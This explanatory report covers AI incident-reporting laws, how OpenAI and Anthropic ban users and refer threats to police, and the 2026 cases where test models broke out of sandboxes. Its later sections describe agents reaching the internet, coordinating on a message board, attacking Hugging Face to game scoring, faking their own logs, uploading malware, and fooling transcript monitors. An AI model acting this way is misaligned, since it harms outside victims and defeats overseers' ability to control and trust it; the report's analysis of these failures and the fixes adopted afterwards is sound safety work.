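Three laws now require AI companies to report some failures to governments. They cover fairly extreme events, and only the Cyber Resilience Act clearly requires a company to tell the affected users as well.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
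| EU AI Act, since 2 August 2025 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | A flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe security incident | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | A national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; affected users must also hear |

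SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and the second is loss of control over a model, but both count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Reports of these incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, so customers normally won't see them.

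The AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that follow the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A model's break-in at another company, like those Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, could fall under the five-day rule. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

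The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to ordinary product security work. It covers software sold in the EU, including remote services the software needs to function, but may not cover a service people use only through a website. After the first two notices, a company must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the second notice for a severe incident. The 24-hour deadline for the first notice starts when the company becomes aware of the exploitation, so a company that monitors its products badly may have less to report.

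Even if all three laws had been in force at the time, they probably wouldn't have required companies to disclose EchoLeak or Guan's attacks. The flaws had caused no deaths or catastrophe, and researchers had demonstrated them, but no criminals were known to have used them. Companies could still decide for themselves whether to tell customers about a critical flaw that no attacker had yet exploited.

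In Europe, that should change on 11 December 2027, when most of the remaining duties in the Cyber Resilience Act begin to apply. After releasing a security update, a company will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected products and what users should do. It can delay this to give users time to install the update, much as Anthropic does with technical details. The rule might not cover tools like the ones Guan attacked, because the Act exempts open-source software that a company doesn't supply commercially, and because a company might argue that a new line in a system prompt isn't a security update.

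## When do companies ban a user or call the police?

Incident-reporting laws mostly cover failures of AI systems and flaws in products. When the danger comes from a user, companies have much more freedom to decide when to close the account and when to call the police. A mistake can send officers to a harmless person's home or leave a planned attack unreported.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, flag a conversation or account. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged activity in context, because software can flag a threat that is part of a crime novel. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately,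 close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

OpenAI bans users for breaking its rules, but most bans, even those for violence, don't lead to a police referral. In a small number of cases, investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall risk, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Anthropic can also take the milder measures it uses against suspected spammers, such as steering Claude's answers, switching off a tool or sending a warning.

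Companies have less discretion over child sexual abuse material, which US law requires online services to report once they know about it. Both companies compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

### What reviewers and the police can see

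An OpenAI reviewer can see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The company limits reviewers' access to user information, and they work on secure systems under confidentiality rules. Even with these safeguards, someone who has told ChatGPT about a divorce or an illness may find it unpleasant that a stranger can read about it after a mistaken flag.

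Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI gives user data to police and other government agencies only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). It received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in only one case. In the first half of 2026 it received 28.

OpenAI can also contact the police without a request from them. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of one such case, explains that the US Stored Communications Act permits this in an emergency but doesn't require it. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. If most of them concerned emergencies, as the company's criteria suggest, OpenAI now reports emergencies to the police far more often than it receives emergency requests from them. The strict rules for answering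 requests therefore cover only part of the information the police receive from OpenAI.

### A scam operation in Cambodia

Reviewers can often judge a threat from one person's conversations, but organised crime usually requires a longer investigation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the people behind the accounts were doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are, then ban the accounts.

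OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that began with a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's investigators traced a network of ChatGPT accounts to Cambodia, probably in or around the border city of Poipet. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages to victims, run fake dating profiles, and produce forged passports and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. They often gained someone's trust through romance before suggesting an investment. Some posed as police officers and demanded fines for invented crimes.

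The network also used ChatGPT for office work. Users recorded employees' debts and salary deductions, and some conversations appeared to describe detention and escape attempts. Some of the people sending the scam messages may therefore have been trafficking victims. This complicates a referral to the police, who might rescue a worker or prosecute them.

OpenAI banned the scam network's accounts, shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities, and tried to make it harder for the network to return. It estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars. It couldn't verify the losses, and its report mentions no arrests or recovered money. The bans probably helped less than the shared information, because a gang that loses ChatGPT can switch to another model and keep contacting victims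 on WhatsApp.

Office work also exposed a Russian influence operation that OpenAI reported in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, not to create propaganda. The reports described a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI banned the accounts and informed the authorities.

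### Why more bans can mean better or worse safety

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Another attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. Banning the account is a poor response to that kind of theft, because the account belongs to a victim.

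Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they aren't typical misuse. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable was public for less than three months of the period, and investigators may have missed some misuse.

Like counts of flagged conversations, ban counts can rise just because detection has improved or the company has tightened its rules. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, but it included only cases with enough detail to assess. Even a complete count of bans would leave out users the company failed to detect. OpenAI learned of the Cambodian network from another company, and its checks for banned users later failed in a much more serious case.

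### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, but the company found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

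OpenAI employees debated whether to contact law enforcement about the conversations, which described violent scenarios, according to CGTN's (2026) account of Wall Street Journal reporting. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary of the same reporting by the law firm Edelson, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to alert Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter confirms the review and its result but doesn't mention a debate.

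OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). After the police named the shooter, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company then gave this account to the police.

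Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and asked for a direct point of contact between the company and Canadian police. O'Leary agreed two days later. She also promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of repeat offenders, regularly check the thresholds in its automated systems, and work with the government on the criteria for referrals and transparency about them.

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. Reviewers now recognise that a person may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these rules the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have reviewed its recent bans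 for violence and might have found the account in time. O'Leary did not mention such a review in the letter.

In April, Sam Altman apologised to the community for not alerting the police. Four days later, OpenAI published its account of how it handles violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that the account didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is possible, but the call would have come about eight months before the attack, and its effect would have depended on what the police could do with the shooter's ChatGPT conversations. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge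 shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist has since revealed some of them and reported that ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. Canada's federal government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

With hindsight, the decision in June 2025 was wrong. It is harder to tell whether the threshold was unreasonable at the time, because OpenAI hasn't said how many similar accounts it banned without a referral, or how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

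### A referral that ended in a guilty plea

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. He soon wrote about raping and killing his former girlfriend, and said he would do it by the end of the month. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, human reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI.

In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages to ChatGPT. The file didn't include ChatGPT's replies, so deputies couldn't see whether the chatbot had calmed him down or encouraged him. One deputy still concluded that the messages looked like rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. When deputies checked on the woman, she had screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated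 stalking, and received eight years' probation without prison, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage.

He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns (박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the referral led the police to a woman who was being stalked and had evidence of it. That is a good result even if he never meant to kill her. The case was fairly easy because he had described a victim, a method and a deadline.

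Anthropic also reports users to law enforcement. In October, its human reviewers flagged a conversation in which a Florida woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. Another report from Anthropic led police to visit a man in South Korea who had threatened the company's headquarters. They found no dangerous materials (Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*).

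### How the published rules differ

OpenAI tells the public more clearly than Anthropic does when it will call the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic has not published a threshold for its referrals. The lack of a published threshold matters especially when someone threatens Anthropic itself, as in the South Korean case, because the company is then judging a danger to its own staff.

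| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | Ban for bannable offences; "zero-tolerance" for help with violence | Steered answers or warnings; account closure in severe cases |
| Threat to someone else | Police referral if the risk is imminent and credible | Makes referrals, but has no published threshold according to Brinsa |
| Risk of self-harm | Crisis resources; possible alert to a teenager's parents | Training to respond with care; a separate public protocol |

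Both companies treat self-harm mainly as a reason to help the user. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people to local crisis services and, in the most serious cases, to emergency help. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI's reporting rules treat self-harm separately from threats to others, and the company doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police. If a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, but it shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe and doesn't let them read the conversations. In April it was preparing a feature that would let adults choose a trusted person to receive such alerts. Anthropic's work with the crisis support company ThroughLine had a similar aim.

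The different treatment makes sense, because a suicidal person who expects a visit from the police may stop talking to anyone. Some people with violent thoughts may go silent for the same reason, but in their case the company also has to consider a possible victim who doesn't know about the conversation.

### Should companies call the police sooner?

One argument for a lower threshold for calling the police is that an unnecessary police visit is frightening and intrusive, but a missed warning can lead to several deaths. People planning violence also have no reason to give a chatbot all the details, so a company that waits for a target, a weapon and a date will miss some of these people. A ban alone may make things worse, because the person can move to another service, where the company can no longer see what they write.

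Nearly everyone who writes about violence is harmless, so a lower threshold for calling the police would mostly add reports about novelists, angry people and people with intrusive thoughts. Each mistaken report gives the police private conversations, takes officers away from better leads, and can cause a dangerous confrontation. Reviewers can't interview the user or the people around them, and may know little about local slang or the local police.

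Privacy critics also fear that users who are never reported will censor themselves and hide problems they need help with, according to 虎嗅网. It compares the dilemma over reporting users to the *Tarasoff* case, in which California's highest court held that therapists may have to protect someone their patient threatens. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while an AI company scans the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, most of whom never agreed to anything like therapy.

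Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lower threshold raised OpenAI's police referrals from 200 to 2,000 a quarter, and that one of the extra 1,800 prevented a murder. Many people would accept 1,799 unnecessary police visits in exchange. They might not if the visits also led 100,000 distressed users to stop asking for help, since a few of them might then hurt themselves or someone else. The right threshold depends on how often police visits prevent violence and how many people stop asking for help because of monitoring. Companies have published almost nothing on either.

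OpenAI seems right to have stopped expecting a target, means and timing before referring a user to the police, since a person can be dangerous without spelling out a plan. The evidence for going much further is weak. The company reported more than 200 referrals without a breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) or a baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so the figure doesn't show how many led the police to a real danger. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027.

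Companies can also act earlier without involving the police. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when recent chats contained warning signs. It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. These measures burden a harmless user much less than a police visit would, so OpenAI can reasonably use them on weaker evidence. But ending a conversation doesn't protect a potential victim if the user is already determined to attack, and the company would still have to decide whether to call the police.

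## Why did product safeguards not protect internal tests in 2026?

The classifiers and reviewers that catch violent ChatGPT users monitor customer conversations. In 2026, safeguards like these didn't cover many of AI companies' own experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' computers while trying to complete exercises in the companies' cybersecurity tests. The models ran without most of the safeguards used in ChatGPT and Claude.

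### Why the companies switched safeguards off

Companies test a new model's hacking skills before release to learn how much protection it needs. If a classifier blocked hacking requests during the test, a model that can break into a web browser might score close to zero, and the company might then release it with weak safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ran these tests without the cyber classifiers that customers get, although the Claude models kept their ordinary safety training.

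This is a good reason to remove the classifiers, but not to forgo monitoring. Software that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person has little effect on the score unless the person stops the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that went wrong. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

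With the classifiers off and little monitoring, both companies depended heavily on sandboxes. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it let models install software from a shared server that had one. Anthropic ran its tests in another company's sandbox and admits that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the sandbox's configuration.

OpenAI already had much of the protection that its internal tests lacked. Its Codex product had a system prompt that encouraged the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that could review risky actions before they ran. Research staff used simpler, generic prompts. The product's protections did not apply to internal tests automatically, and OpenAI decided that the tests needed them only after the break-in.

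### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent, a separate running copy of a model, had to work alone and offline. But during training in May, agents had begun leaving each other notes on the shared software server, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet through it. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows what staff knew at each stage.

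| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board; forbidden internet access | The information didn't reach the leaders of the July response in a form they understood |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the shared server | Took the server offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
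| 7 July | No known open weakness | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a breach the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face, then the public the next day |

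Restarting the tests on 7 July was probably the worst of these decisions. On 5 July, responders had treated the problem as an ordinary security flaw. They fixed it, removed the exposed credentials and reported it to the server software's developer. That would be a sensible response to a bug, but the agents still had the same difficult tasks and the same tendency to look for ways around them. On 8 July, the agents got back onto the internet by a different route.

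The leaders of that response didn't know what the late May observations meant. It is surprising that they didn't know about the message board at all, because OpenAI says the responders on 27 June had linked their alert to agents using one. So at least two groups of staff had seen the board before 5 July. Either they didn't pass the information up, or it didn't sound important when they did.

Part of the reason may be that the problem belonged partly to security and partly to alignment. A security engineer would look for the flaw that let an intruder in, while an alignment researcher would ask why the model kept looking for flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first saw the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of misaligned behaviour. The number of tests probably also contributed.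 Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI runs many tests at once, which makes them hard for staff to watch.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. It conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary for general readers. "Should have" is more accurate, because staff had an alert, an explanation of it and two weeks to act before the break-in.

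The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

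### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. All three break-ins involved a sandbox run by Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that it did.

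In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it identified the target as real.

The review missed a fourth case because staff, to finish quickly, had relied on an AI agent to search for tests with internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. One recorded a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the first three cases dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

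Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search independently found all four known cases, which is the main reason it is much better evidence than the first review. It found nothing else as serious, but because it looked for signs of internet access, it could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

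In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had "arguably reasonably" believed that the real internet was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after staff reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

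In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop attacking as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models, but in most reruns the model kept attacking. A simulated copy of the PyPI test provided better evidence of progress. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

The diagnosis matters because closing the internet connection ends an operational failure, but a model that explains away evidence could also do so in other settings. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

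Detection failed in different ways at the two companies. OpenAI's tools raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but staff misjudged them. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know the connection was open until Anthropic's review, and the two victims Anthropic could reach by late July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

### Would the product safeguards have worked?

Both companies later tested their safeguards against what had happened.

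| Safeguard | Result when tested afterwards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT's harness and system prompt | Tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |
| OpenAI: automatic review of risky actions in Codex | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| OpenAI: monitor of models' reasoning, as deployed in late August | Would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |
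| Anthropic: Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the three main incidents |
| Anthropic: classifiers that check Claude Code when it works without asking permission | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic: new monitors that block actions live | Catch the behaviour reliably |
| Anthropic: new monitors that read transcripts afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

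The hundredfold figure comes from a test that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, Codex's harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and prompt had a similar effect, reducing the tendency to less than 1% of its former level.

It is hard to tell how much this would have helped in July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven if it applied evenly. But the agents relied on each other's discoveries. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest to use. Seven agents might therefore still have done serious damage, or they might have given up without the others' help. OpenAI writes only that the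 tendency "can" fall this far, so the reduction may be smaller in other conditions.

The result for OpenAI's monitor overstates what the company could have detected in July, because it didn't have that version then. While studying the incident, staff improved the monitoring to better recognise the kinds of behaviour they had found. A monitor should do well on a case its designers have just studied, so a better test would be an incident they hadn't seen. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and on 27 June the test continued even though the alert had worked.

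Anthropic's results are more informative because one of the safeguards failed. The monitors that read transcripts afterwards would not have flagged Mythos 5 because they accepted its written reasoning that the environment was simulated and so nobody was being harmed. OpenAI could have the same problem, since it is relying heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and these may repeat the model's mistakes.

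The results suggest that a company can measure hacking skill while keeping most of its other protection. It has to remove the classifiers that refuse hacking tasks, but it can probably keep a monitor that allows attacks on the assigned target and stops attacks on anything else. The product's system prompt is also worth keeping if the model still tries as hard at the permitted part of the test.

### Who can stop a test now?

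After the incident, OpenAI began paging staff at any hour for its most severe alerts. It now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. They can also end the experiment.

Under the new rule, on-call staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop the test. The rule also gives them more power over a test than safety staff have over a launch, since only OpenAI's leadership can refuse a release. That seems right, because restarting a test a day late usually does much less harm than missing a launch date.

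The rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI was still working out in August what counts as severe, so it is unclear whether the 27 June warning would have qualified. Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. In July, more than 50 of them found the new message board within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. OpenAI is building a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page. False alarms could also be a problem, since people whose work is repeatedly stopped for nothing will want a higher threshold.

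A rule about restarting test runs would have mattered most in July. OpenAI promised to clarify who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it, but in its August documents it did not name a specific job. The company was also reorganising its safety teams that summer, which probably made it harder to name one.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models like Astra, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools.

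Anthropic built a classifier that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of conditions, which it follows internally as well:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
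- The model first tries to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
- The prompt states which systems the model may attack, and gives boundaries as instructions.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if the model leaves its permitted scope.

The condition about prompts is sensible and easy to meet. When a prompt said "You do not have internet access" and Claude found that it did, it could conclude that the internet was fake. "You should not access the internet" remains clear whether or not there is a connection. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hadn't published the exact prompt its agents received. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether that prompt had the same fault.

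Requiring every task to have a known solution is harder. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping them would remove much of the temptation to cheat. But nobody knows for certain which of them are impossible, and a test made up only of solved problems can't show that a model is better than its predecessors at the hardest problems.

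Both companies also paused work. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible for the attack. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It resumed outside cyber tests by the end of August, once the new conditions were in place.

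Pausing training made sense because training had probably contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a high score. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. After that training, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations in simulations. Better containment therefore solves only part of the problem.

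### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

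They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool the test's scoring system, which they wrongly believed would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Many early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to generate them.

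Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, and all of these fakes were small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. METR and Redwood found no successful large-scale deception, but they couldn't rule it out.

The investigators believe their transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the agents' message board activity in the period they studied, so the evidence about what the agents did is fairly strong. The evidence about safeguards is much weaker, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave them out of the investigation. The investigators also didn't examine how OpenAI responded, how the behaviour arose in training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which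 excluded the warnings in May and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the hundredfold reduction and the claim about earlier detection.

The investigators faced other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they said they disclosed whenever it withheld anything important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model involved. They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and warned that it might have been too charitable to the agents. They also admitted that their wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

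The attack faded as many agents stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood thought OpenAI had probably ended some of the tests without realising what the agents were doing, which would mean that Hugging Face was saved partly by luck.

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. That is a bit harsh on OpenAI, which extended the visit from two days to six and supplied more data when the investigators asked. METR wants investigations of root causes in which outsiders can run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards this. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended,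 covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

### Congress and the European Commission

In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic, asking about monitoring and safety controls, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Nineteen members also asked the Speaker of the House to arrange hearings with both chief executives (MeriTalk). After the companies replied, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had led the effort, told both on 2 September that their answers were "insufficient" and that they should have released their logs.

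Casar's best point against Anthropic is that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Anthropic's decision to start looking only after OpenAI's announcement supports this criticism. Casar (2026) also objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that its product safeguards would have prevented the incidents. A week later, Anthropic partly answered this objection by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript and its monitor test results, including the failure.

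Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected during some earlier tests, and Casar's letter to OpenAI (2026) complained that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied this in any document. If the report is right, the problem was more serious than a failure to extend safeguards to research, because somebody had also removed existing protection. Casar overstates the criticism that OpenAI let its tests continue after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July, since OpenAI did interrupt them in July, though only until the 7th.

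OpenAI faces a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents and create a senior post for AI security in the Commerce Department, according to CFO Dive.

The European Commission could act sooner. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which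 cites Bloomberg. Officially, it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers tests on models inside a company. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Under a broad reading of the exemption, the law, much like the companies' own safeguards, would be strong for the released product but weak for a more dangerous version still in testing.

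## How far can outsiders check these teams' claims?

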